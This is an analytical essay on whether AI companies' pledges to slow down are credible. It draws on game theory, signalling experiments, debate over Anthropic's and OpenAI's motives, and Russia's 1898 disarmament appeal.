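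A developer may pledge restraint after it has ordered the chips and planned the training runs for its next few models. If rivals can't see those decisions, its pledge resembles the messages that senders wrote after they had chosen.

### How far a pledge should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what a company should make of a pledge when it doesn't know its rival's type. Suppose that half of all possible rivals would really restrain, and that all of these pledge to do so. A share *m* of the other half, who will race, make the same pledge. Out of 100 rivals, 50 restrainers and 50*m* racers pledge, so the chance that a rival who has pledged will restrain is

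50 / (50 + 50*m*) = 1 / (1 + *m*).

| Share of racers who pledge (*m*) | Chance that a rival who pledges will restrain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1/4 | 80% |
| 1/2 | 67% |
| 3/4 | 57% |
| 1 | 50% |

The chance reaches the assurance game's two-thirds threshold only if at most half of the racers pledge.

If companies that intend to race lose nothing by pledging restraint, they have little reason not to pledge. Aumann's argument implies that all of them will, which leaves the listening company's estimate of the chance of restraint unchanged at 50 percent. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, 64 of the 81 senders who defected (79 percent) had promised not to. If racing companies pledged at that rate, a pledge would raise the estimate from 50 to 56 percent, and the company that heard it would still race.

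If the company also starts out believing that only a fifth of rivals would restrain themselves, the pledge is enough to justify its own restraint only if at most one in eight of the rivals that intend to race would make it. If the company starts out believing that two thirds would, it could restrain itself without any pledge.

Silence would be more revealing than a pledge in this example. Every restrainer pledges, so a rival that says nothing is certain to race, which gives racers one more reason to sign. (In practice a sincere company might stay silent on its lawyers' advice, or because it dislikes the wording, so its silence would prove less.)

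### What free talk can still do

Cheap talk is most useful between actors who already want restraint and have good reason to think the others do too. They may be racing only because each fears that the others will, and in Barcelona a message on a slip of paper was usually enough to remove that fear.

The parties can also use talk to settle what to limit, how to measure it and when to start, though this is harder when they prefer different terms. Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces that they will go to their own favourite, both announcements are believable, but the couple still haven't agreed where to go. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position after their essays of 30 November. Even if both sincerely want a limit, they still have to agree on its terms.

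Honest talk can also lead to the worse outcome. Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which players had good reason to tell the truth. Only about half of the announcements were cooperative, and pairs tended to settle on the safe outcome, which gave each player 900 points instead of 1,000. Companies that see only a small gain from joint restraint might truthfully tell each other that they plan to race.

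In an arms race, free messages can reveal something about a country's type. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* describes three types: a very tough type, a normal type that arms only if it is almost sure its opponent will, and a fairly tough type that wants to do whatever its opponent does. Messages can be informative because the types want different things from the exchange. The fairly tough type cares most about finding out what its opponent will do, while the other two mainly want to make the opponent less likely to arm. But the very tough and normal types, which a rival most needs to tell apart, have the same reason to sound conciliatory.

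A public pledge also leaves a record that outsiders can compare with later statements and conduct. Exact pledges are the easiest to check, because a company that promises to wait 14 days and waits 10 has clearly broken its pledge.

Aumann's argument no longer holds if the penalty for being caught breaking a promise is large enough. In the assurance game, a company that plans to race scores 3 instead of 2 if it deceives its rival. If it would lose more than that one-point gain by breaking a public promise, it does better not to make one, so a rival that hears the promise has some evidence that the company doesn't plan to race.

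## Which costs separate real restraint from a pretence?

A rival that can't rely on a company's words can look at what the company has given up, or stands to lose, to back them up. A *costly signal* is an act whose cost can reveal the actor's type or change what it will later want to do. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed, using job applicants as his example, as Farrell and Rabin do, that a high cost is not enough by itself.

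Suppose employers pay 2 more to anyone they think is able, and the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to a cost of 1 for an able applicant and 3 for a less able one. An able applicant gains 1 by getting the degree, and a less able one would lose 1. Only able applicants get degrees, so employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the courses teach nothing useful. If the cost were 1 for everyone, everyone would get a degree and employers could not use it to identify able applicants.

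A signal is *separating* if one type sends it and the other does not. For a pledge of restraint, this requires two things:

- A sincere company must gain at least as much from its rivals' trust as the signal costs it.
- A company that means to race must find that the signal costs more than their trust is worth.

Sincere companies and pretenders must therefore differ in what the signal costs them or in what they gain from trust.

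### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for national leaders to back up a threat or commitment. They can *sink costs* by spending something they can't get back, as when they pay to mobilize troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for instance by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking.

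In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more kinds of costly signal by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for a company that pledges to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | It gives a large sum to public safety research |
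| Instalment | Later | No | It pays for outside inspectors for five years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the pledge | It signs a contract with a heavy fine for racing |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps the pledge | It leaves a deposit that it gets back only if it holds back |

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk costs), tools that account for the use of chips in data centres (instalment costs) and investment in models that are easier to interpret (reducible costs).

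Spending on good test facilities and interpretable models is weak evidence of restraint, because a company that meant to race would want them too. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes the same point about research on getting models to follow written rules. Developers already have reasons to do this research, so only spending beyond what they would have spent anyway can count as a signal.

Another weakness of instalment costs is that the sender may stop incurring them. A company that promises inspectors five years of access can end that access after one. Quek notes that such a signal may need a separate penalty to support it.

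In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff. This may be partly because real signals mix the two kinds. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) models mobilization as a sunk cost that also ties leaders' hands, because it raises their chance of winning a war. Bluffing is possible in that model.

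Leaders also probably don't want to tie their hands. Reiter (2025) argues, in the introduction to a book on the subject, that states and leaders avoid doing so to stay flexible. Amodei's description of Anthropic's waiting period as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, fits this pattern.

Quek tested how people judge the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. All participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a territory. The threat cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry it out.

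| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more credible only when X could recover it by following through. With the other three kinds of cost, people trusted a low-cost threat no more than one that cost nothing. Even a high instalment cost did not clearly make the threat more credible, perhaps because people discount future costs.

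These were threats, and a promise of restraint may work differently. A leader who really would fight for a territory probably wants it more than one who is bluffing, and so gains more if the threat works. With a promise not to race, a leader who is pretending often has more to gain.

### Why spending money does not prove restraint

Take one AI company that would keep a pledge not to race and another that would rather break it. Compare each with its position if rivals ignored the pledge, and suppose that their trust is worth:

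- 4 to the sincere company;
- 6 to the pretender if it races behind the pledge;
- 2 to the pretender if it keeps its word.

Now suppose rivals will trust a company only if it first pays a sunk cost. The table shows what each company would have left after paying, assuming the pretender races.

| Sunk cost | Sincere company | Pretender |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | −3 | −1 |

Both companies would pay a sunk cost of 3, only the pretender would pay 5, and neither would pay 7. So no sunk cost can deter the pretender without also deterring the sincere company, and a very lavish gesture might even be grounds for suspicion. Instalment costs fail too because, like sunk costs, the company pays them whether or not it races.

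A penalty for racing after a pledge works differently, because the sincere company never incurs it and keeps its 4. The pretender gets 2 if it keeps its word, and 6 minus the penalty if it races. If the penalty is 3, racing still yields 3, so it races. Any penalty above 4 reduces the yield from racing to less than 2, so it keeps its word.

Both companies then sign and comply. A rival still cannot tell which company is sincere, but it no longer needs to know. Changing incentives is therefore different from revealing intentions. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating the two, which scholars of international relations had often confused: sinking costs is a form of signalling, while tying hands is a form of commitment.

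A penalty for breaking the pledge can sometimes reveal intentions as well. Suppose the pretender would get −1 from honest restraint and 2 from having no pledge. If the penalty is above 6, the pretender does worse by signing whether it races or not, so it doesn't sign, and a signature is then good evidence of sincerity.

### A concession that an exploiter would refuse

Sunk costs don't separate the sincere company from the pretender in the example, because both spend the same amount and the pretender gains more from being trusted. A concession can separate them if it costs the pretender more. Trust is worth 4 to the sincere company and 6 to the pretender, so if a concession costs the sincere company 1 and the pretender 7, the sincere company still gains 3 by making it and the pretender would lose 1.

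Kydd (2000) explained in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can reassure each other this way if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. They probably are, because both types lose if they hold back and a rival takes advantage, but only an untrustworthy state also gives up something it wanted by not taking advantage of others.

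In Kydd's model, two players choose between restraint and racing in two successive rounds. Neither knows whether the other is sincere, with assurance payoffs, or an exploiter, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use these numbers for the second round:

| What happens | Sincere player gets | Exploiter gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 1 |
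| It races and the other restrains | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It restrains and the other races | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a number representing how much is at stake. An exploiter that shows restraint in the first round gives up an immediate gain in the hope of exploiting a trusting rival in the second.

Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is sincere, and everyone treats restraint in the first round as proof of sincerity. The average totals over both rounds are then as follows.

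| First-round stakes, relative to the second | Sincere player: restrain or race | Exploiter: restrain or race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 or 0.07, so it restrains | 0.60 or 0.13, so it restrains |
| 1 | 0.67 or 0.33, so it restrains | 0.33 or 0.67, so it races |
| 3 | 0.67 or 1.00, so it races | −0.33 or 2.00, so it races |

A small first step doesn't show that a player is sincere, because an exploiter would take it too. A very large one is too dangerous even for a sincere player. With these payoffs, the first step separates the two types if its stakes are more than two thirds of the later stakes but less than double them.

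Kydd concludes that there is always a first step of the right size, however little the players trust each other. Less trust requires a smaller step and leaves less margin for error. If each player sees only a one-in-ten chance that the other is sincere, the stakes of the first step have to be between 20 and 25 percent of the later stakes. To choose the right step, a company would need to know quite precisely how much its rival distrusted it.

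If an AI company delayed a model that was not going to be ready anyway, the step would be too small to show real restraint. Keeping a clearly superior model out of its own AI research for several months would be more informative, because an exploiter would want to use the model there. It would also put a sincere company at real risk if its rivals pressed on. Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who cut Soviet forces in Europe without waiting for the West to do the same.

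Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money with randomly chosen partners. As the model predicts, pairs of sincere players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. The share of first-round acts of restraint that came from sincere players rose from under 60 percent at the lowest stakes to nearly 85 percent at the highest.

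The concessions built less trust than Kydd's model predicts. When players started with only a one-in-three chance of meeting a sincere partner, 60 to 80 percent of sincere pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. The model is therefore a better guide to which concessions are worth making than to how much trust they will produce.

### Promising not to use overwhelming power

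*Demonstrating Restraint* examines an American promise not to use a decisive lead in AI to trample adversaries. This promise is much harder to make credible. Such a lead would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let a country get its way against any rival and keep that power indefinitely.

The paper models this as a game between country A, which is about to gain the advantage, and country B. It uses letters for the payoffs, but illustrative numbers make the argument easier to follow:

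1. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and sends a signal. B can see the signal but not A's type.
2. B decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side 10.
3. If B does not attack, A gains overwhelming power. Using it against B is worth 40 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained A, and costs B 100. If A does not use it, both get 0.

If A is restrained, it would bear a cost of up to 10 to win B's trust, because trust saves it from a war. If A is aggressive, it would bear up to 50, because trust would also let it dominate B. Any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive state would therefore make a restrained one prefer war. The aggressive state, which B most needs to identify, has the strongest reason to imitate good behaviour. Instalment costs don't help B tell the two apart either.

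Both types hold back if the penalty for using the power is at least 40, the whole gain from domination. A reducible cost, which A recovers by holding back, must also be at least 40 to have this effect. The penalty separates the types only if an aggressive A would rather fight at once than leave its power unused, perhaps because it fears that others will catch up. The penalty must then also be at least 50, so that an aggressive A prefers even war to signing and then breaking its word.

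The prospect of overwhelming power makes it harder to set such a penalty. One difficulty, which the paper calls the *power shift problem*, is that a penalty A accepts today must still outweigh what A could gain once it is far stronger. If AI makes A much richer, a sum that looks huge now may look trivial later, and other countries may no longer be able to make A pay it. A's good behaviour while others can constrain it is also weak evidence of how it would behave when they can't.

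The *type shift problem* is that A's intentions may change. A new government may take office, or the existing one may be tempted by power. Under the paper's formula, B will refrain from war only if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is at most the loss from war divided by B's loss from A's domination. Here those losses are 10 and 100, so the limit is 10 percent.

The formula makes most sense if "aggressive" means aggressive enough to ignore the penalty. With a penalty of 60, a state that comes to value domination at 40 would still hold back, so B need only worry about a future government that would value domination at more than 60. A large enough penalty therefore also helps against changing intentions, which evidence of present goodwill cannot do.

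Both problems become easier to manage if B is uncertain about the threat. B may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would want to use it in this way. Suppose B gives each of these conditions a 50 percent chance, given that the earlier ones hold. B then puts the chance that A destroys it at 12.5 percent, slightly above the 10 percent at which B would choose war. Lowering just the last estimate from 50 to below 40 percent would keep the peace. Imperfect signals might achieve that, even though they could never reassure a rival that was certain A would destroy it.

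B may also expect any American advantage to be temporary. If so, the promise has to hold only until B catches up, not forever.

### What carries over to a promise not to race

The argument against sunk costs also applies to AI companies whenever trust is worth more to a company that would race than to one that would hold back. That seems likely if a secret lead is valuable. Rivals could then learn little from a company's spending on safety about whether it would keep a pledge to slow down.

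The power shift problem also applies to companies, but less severely. A billion-dollar fine might deter a company today but look like an ordinary business expense if racing could bring it control of a far larger market, so the penalty has to grow with the potential gain. However, a company that breaks a pledge to slow down cannot immediately escape courts, governments and competitors, as a state with overwhelming power might. If they notice the breach early, they can still impose a serious penalty.

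The type shift problem also applies to companies, because their leaders may be replaced. Penalties that would bind a successor therefore matter more than evidence of the current leader's character.

Promises not to race are harder to believe than the promises in the paper's model. In that model, a country that refuses to trust its rival has to start a war, so it will put up with some doubt. An AI company that distrusts a competitor only has to keep training its models, which is easy and familiar, so it may need much more reassurance before it slows down.

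### Who punishes a broken promise of restraint?

Making a promise in public is the easiest way to arrange a penalty for breaking it, because a speaker who breaks it will lose standing. Political scientists call leaders' loss of standing with their own public an *audience cost*. Countries can also lose their reputation abroad.

*Demonstrating Restraint* cites a survey experiment as evidence that such losses can make assurances credible. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a scenario set in the 2030s in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Some participants, chosen at random, also read that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace. Participants then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments. The build-up was the same in both versions, so any difference in ratings came from the broken commitment.

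| Country | Fall in the average rating | Fall in the share likely to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.40 points | 18 percentage points |
| Japan | 0.16 points | 5 percentage points (may be due to chance) |

Breaking the commitment hurt both countries' credibility, but it hurt America's rival more than its ally. It had less effect on the other attitudes the experiment measured, which were support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and the citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons of these attitudes showed a clear fall, and willingness to work with the government did not clearly fall for either country. The experiment measured what onlookers think after a breach, so it doesn't show whether the prospect of their disapproval would stop a government from breaking a commitment.

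The evidence that voters punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint is mixed. One American experiment found that people disapprove of a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, but a later attempt to replicate this failed. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that American voters would be unlikely to punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

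AI companies have a similar problem with their investors, who may be pleased if a company drops a pledge that was costing it money. Employees and customers are more likely to object. In the worked example, their objections would have to reduce the company's payoff by more than 4, the amount it gains by racing instead of keeping its word.

Rivals also have to know that the punishment would come. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026), which reports a survey experiment with 1,404 participants in the United States, points out that audience costs can't work as a signal if people in the other country don't recognize them. The same is true of companies. If half of a company's researchers would resign over a broken pledge, that might be enough to make the company keep it, but a competitor that didn't know this would have no reason to slow down.

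## Why might an actor that means to race call for restraint?

In the examples so far, an actor that only pretended to favor restraint gained only if its rivals trusted it and slowed down. But legislators, customers and investors also hear a company's call for restraint, so a company that means to race may benefit from making one even if no rival believes it.

### Six motives

An actor that is behind may want time to catch up, as Russia did in 1898, when the Tsar called for a halt to an arms build-up that his country could hardly afford. An actor that is ahead may want to prevent others from overtaking it. If everyone stops for a year, a leader that was six months ahead is still six months ahead when they start again.

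A large company may call for restraint to raise its rivals' costs. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose every AI developer had to spend $50 million a year on audits. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), so the audits would cost less than a tenth of one percent of that. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would have to spend half of its revenue. If several start-ups gave up and their customers brought Anthropic another $80 million in profit, Anthropic would end up $30 million better off.

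Companies may also call for restraint to prevent harsher rules. Berkowitz suggested this motive in September. At the time, legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

Warnings can also serve as advertising, because a model that could take over the internet must be very capable. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, uses "criti-hype" to mean criticism that repeats a company's boasts but presents them as bad news. Finally, a company may want to look responsible so that the public tolerates it and investors trust it with their money.

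| Explanation of the call | Who would make it | Terms the speaker would want | What the speaker would do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining time | An actor that is behind | An immediate halt that covers the leaders | Lose interest once it has caught up |
| Freezing the ranking | The leader | Equal limits on everyone, which preserve its lead | Drop the idea if a rival overtakes it |
| Raising rivals' costs | A large company with smaller competitors | Audits and licences that cost every company about the same | Oppose exemptions for small companies |
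| Forestalling harsher rules | A company that expects new laws | Voluntary or mild rules | Go quiet when the threat of legislation fades |
| Advertising | A company with a product to sell | Few limits, if any | Repeat its warnings at each launch and keep selling |
| Reassurance | A company that needs public support or capital | Visible steps that barely affect growth | Promise investors undiminished growth |
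| Sincere concern | Anyone | Limits aimed at the danger, with checks on the speaker too | Keep asking when restraint becomes expensive |

Evidence against one motive does not rule out the others. For instance, a company that supports exemptions for start-ups is probably not trying to crush them, but it could still want to preserve its lead over its main rivals.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Moral and commercial motives often support the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle, also writing in 1983, called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they closed the legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could share their profits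 with politicians who kept it in place. (AI companies have money for politics too. Chalfant (2026), in *AI titans influencing regulation*, reported that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all spending some on it.)

The bootleggers' profits don't make the Baptists any less sincere, and are no evidence about whether Sunday drinking did any harm. But the two groups would disagree about enforcement, because Baptists want the police to arrest bootleggers too, while bootleggers want the law to stay in force but don't want to be arrested for breaking it.

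A single AI company can have both kinds of motive. In that case, whether it accepts enforcement against itself is more informative than whether it supports the rule.

### The charges

The best-known charge against Anthropic is *regulatory capture*. Strictly, this means an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

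Sacks uses "regulatory capture" more broadly, for a company that seeks rules its competitors would struggle to meet. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" while he was still the White House's AI adviser. In March 2026 he objected that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips abroad. But he also allowed that its reasons might be ideological, rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). If so, his disagreement with Anthropic is about policy, and the company may mean what it says.

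By September, Trump's former AI czar was accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking a suspension of antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he wanted to rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of a system of government approval.

Critics with quite different politics suspect a cartel too. Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the AI giants want "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed in mid-September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google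 Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026).

Doctorow explains why the companies might want a cartel. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so each company has to keep spending billions on better models just to keep them. A pact to stop competing would end this, but it would be illegal and would leave the market open to Chinese models that customers can run on their own computers. Fear of superintelligence might persuade the government to remove both obstacles. The Chinese competition is real. In July, Moonshot AI of Beijing released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in blind tests of one kind of coding and cost roughly 40 percent less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

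If Doctorow is right about the motive, the companies really want to slow down together, because a cartel makes money only if its members hold back. That would make their calls for joint restraint more believable, though each member would still be tempted to cheat. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that such a cartel would form, because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join and technology executives seem unable to stop competing.

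Karpf objects that a company winning the race should not set its pace. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. He thinks Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

The June post on recursive self-improvement met with suspicion too. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* pointed out that the post appeared only days after Anthropic had confidentially filed for that share offering. Sceptics can read such warnings as business strategy. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," and the computer scientist Mark Riedl wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

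The timing of Anthropic's warnings is weak evidence that they were meant to help sell shares. The company raised money in May, filed to sell shares in about June and hoped to sell them in the autumn, so almost anything it published in 2026 would have been close to some financial event. Such warnings also might not help sell shares. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to data centres and making business harder for AI companies. The warnings may impress investors and alarm everyone else, but a company that used them as advertising would then have to accept that alarm.

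### The replies

Kahn reports that Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture in August by saying Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models.

In the audit example, Anthropic would still pay $50 million under such an exemption, but it would take no customers from start-ups. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, though a less complete one for competitors just above the threshold, such as a company trying to reach the frontier for the first time.

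OpenAI and Google DeepMind could gain an advantage over smaller competitors from the oversight they propose. In July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body whose voluntary reviews could later become a condition of selling a model. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum that would certify companies and countries. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) noted that large companies already have the lawyers and security teams for certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

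Anthropic can also cite its support for California's SB 53, which requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. It was the only major AI company to support the law publicly. OpenAI said only after the law had passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder.

A Patriot Post column by Erick Erickson raised a sharper objection. Audits cost about the same for every company, while liability grows with the harm a product does, and Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. Erickson says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column. Amodei answered the objection in November, writing that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from liability.

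Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage and is not part of an AI company, defends regulation by comparing it to San Francisco's food safety laws. Big chains probably find these laws easier to follow than small sandwich shops do, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its people are better off with the laws. The comparison shows that a rule can favour large companies and still be worth having. It is less reassuring about competition in AI, because very few companies can afford to train a frontier model even without new rules.

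### What a motive proves

Suppose 50 of 100 AI companies sincerely want joint restraint. If calling for it brings no commercial benefit, perhaps 40 of the sincere companies and 5 of the others will call for it. A company that does is then 89 percent likely to be sincere. Now suppose the call also attracts investors, so 45 companies in each group make it. The chance that a company calling for restraint is sincere falls to 50 percent, the same as for a company picked at random from the 100.

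A commercial motive can therefore make a company's call for restraint worthless as evidence of whether the company is sincere. The call would be evidence of insincerity only if insincere companies were more likely to make it than sincere ones. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that Sacks, a venture capitalist, made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. By the same reasoning, he may gain from light regulation and still be right about it.

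Karpf doubts that Amodei's concern would prevail if it conflicted with the business. This is the commitment problem again, and Karpf's argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere.

The employees who signed the July statement provide a partial check, because their incentives differ from their employers'. Many probably own shares, so they gain if the company does. But 1,134 people had signed by 28 July, so a single signature hardly affects the share price, and the 267 who signed anonymously got no public credit. Researchers also have a selfish reason to want restraint that their employers lack, because automated AI research could take their jobs.

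Even so, the first signatories are not fully independent. Almost half of them worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed. According to notes reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman told reporters at Congress that OpenAI had helped word the statement. Employees of these two companies probably risked little by signing. The 62 from Meta may have risked more, since their company had not championed the statement in the same way.

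### Four tests

Since motives settle so little, it is better to look for conduct that a company would avoid if it meant to race.

*Does it back rules that would hurt it more than its rivals?* Karpf notes that Anthropic already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require, so a mandate would burden its competitors more. Amodei's proposed speed limit is better evidence of sincerity. A leader would have to wait before using its best new model in research, while followers could keep using the models they already had to catch up. If the rule worked that way, it would narrow Anthropic's lead rather than freeze the current ranking.

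*Does it seek exemptions for itself?* The antitrust waiver is hard to judge, because companies might need one for a sincere joint slowdown as well as for a cartel. Its scope would help to distinguish the two, since companies concerned about safety need to discuss training limits but not prices or customers. Amodei wants the government to "mediate or at least enable" the talks, which would make a secret deal harder. But the Civil Aeronautics Board openly kept new airlines out for decades, so officials would also need the independence to refuse the companies' requests. Support in principle is not enough to pass this test. Altman says he is open to mandatory testing before release but that the "right version matters a lot", and outsiders can tell which version he would support only when he backs or opposes a particular bill.

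*Does the actor keep its position when its rank changes?* Amodei favoured regulation in 2023, when OpenAI had the best model, and he still favours it now that Anthropic is ahead. But he has changed his mind about slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, and he began to call for pacing when Anthropic was ahead. He says he changed his mind because the models have become far more dangerous and more useful to study. That may well be true, but Anthropic's rank changed over the same period, so we can't tell from its record whether this was his reason or whether he wanted to keep Anthropic ahead. If a rival overtakes Anthropic and Amodei still wants the same limits, his explanation will be much more credible.

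One test of a company's sincerity is whether it acts before others do. Expecting it to slow down alone is too strict, since a sincere company may refuse too, so smaller steps are a fairer test. Anthropic let in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf faulted Amodei for not making that same sacrifice, so Altman did better by this standard, although Karpf trusts him less. Companies also postpone share offerings for ordinary financial reasons, so the delay will be stronger evidence of sincerity if OpenAI can show what safety work it did in that time.

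## When have states urged disarmament and then armed?

AI developers have called for restraint for only a few years, and outsiders can't read their private plans. States have urged disarmament for more than a century, and archives and defectors have since revealed what some of them were preparing at the time. In every case below, a state that urged restraint was already arming or armed later. Some of these states meant to arm all along. Others made offers they expected their rivals to refuse, or wanted restraint for a while and then changed their minds.

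### Offers that lapsed

Russia's 1898 appeal for disarmament began with concern about new field guns. France was secretly producing one that absorbed its own recoil, so the crew didn't have to re-aim after every shot, and early versions could fire up to 22 rounds a minute. Germany was also introducing a new gun, though it was much slower. In February the Russian war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, briefed Tsar Nicholas II on both. He estimated that quick-firing guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles and its rival Austria-Hungary 100 million. As Stevenson (2018) recounts in *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*, Kuropatkin wanted Russia and Austria-Hungary to put off renewing their artillery for ten years and to ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute.

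Russia's existing guns fired about one round a minute, while the model it was developing fired six. The ban Kuropatkin proposed would therefore have spared Russia the expense of new guns and let it keep the ones it had. This is also a reason to think his proposal was sincere, because Russia would have saved money by keeping the bargain.

The foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, made the plan broader and vaguer. He expected Germany to oppose a pact between Russia and Austria-Hungary, and thought it almost impossible to stop a new invention from spreading. Limits on troops and budgets would be easier to monitor, and might suit Russia, which had a large standing army. His ministry also hoped a peaceful image would help Russia expand in East Asia. His August circular simply proposed a conference. It aimed to stop armaments from growing, not to reduce them, as Hawkins (1986) notes in *Captain Mahan,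 Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*.

Muraviev may have been too hopeful about budgets. France was paying for its new gun from an account officially meant for demolishing the fortifications of Paris.

That same summer, the Russian War Ministry decided it needed quick-firing guns, partly because it wrongly believed that Germany already had them. The agenda Russia circulated in January 1899 covered automatic rifles and dropping explosives from balloons, but omitted the quick-firing guns that had prompted the idea.

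Other governments were suspicious from the start. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany thought, largely correctly, that Russia was trying to escape a military burden it couldn't afford. The British War Office wanted to be sure that the talks were not a ruse to weaken the Royal Navy (Hucker 2015, *British Peace Activism and ‘New’ Diplomacy*). The United States welcomed the conference but would not reduce its own forces, since it was at war with Spain (Day, *Mr. Day to Mr. Hitchcock*). French leaders feared losing their new gun and, with it, a chance to reconquer Alsace-Lorraine.

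When the conference met at The Hague in May 1899, no major power wanted to give up quick-firing guns. The delegates agreed on a permanent court of arbitration instead. Every major army soon adopted the guns, though Russia took until after 1911 to finish re-equipping.

Historians disagree about Russia's motives. Stevenson describes much calculation, but adds that the Tsar had read and met Ivan Bloch, who argued that war was becoming impossibly destructive. Carlton Hayes, in a passage reproduced by Econlib, an online economics library, thought the finance minister, Sergei Witte, had pushed the Tsar into the initiative for practical reasons. Nikolaev and Pavlova (2025), in *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative*, emphasize Russia's part in creating modern international law and its search for a just and stable order. All three accounts could be partly right. The Tsar and his ministers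 wanted different things, so it is hard to say what "Russia" sincerely wanted.

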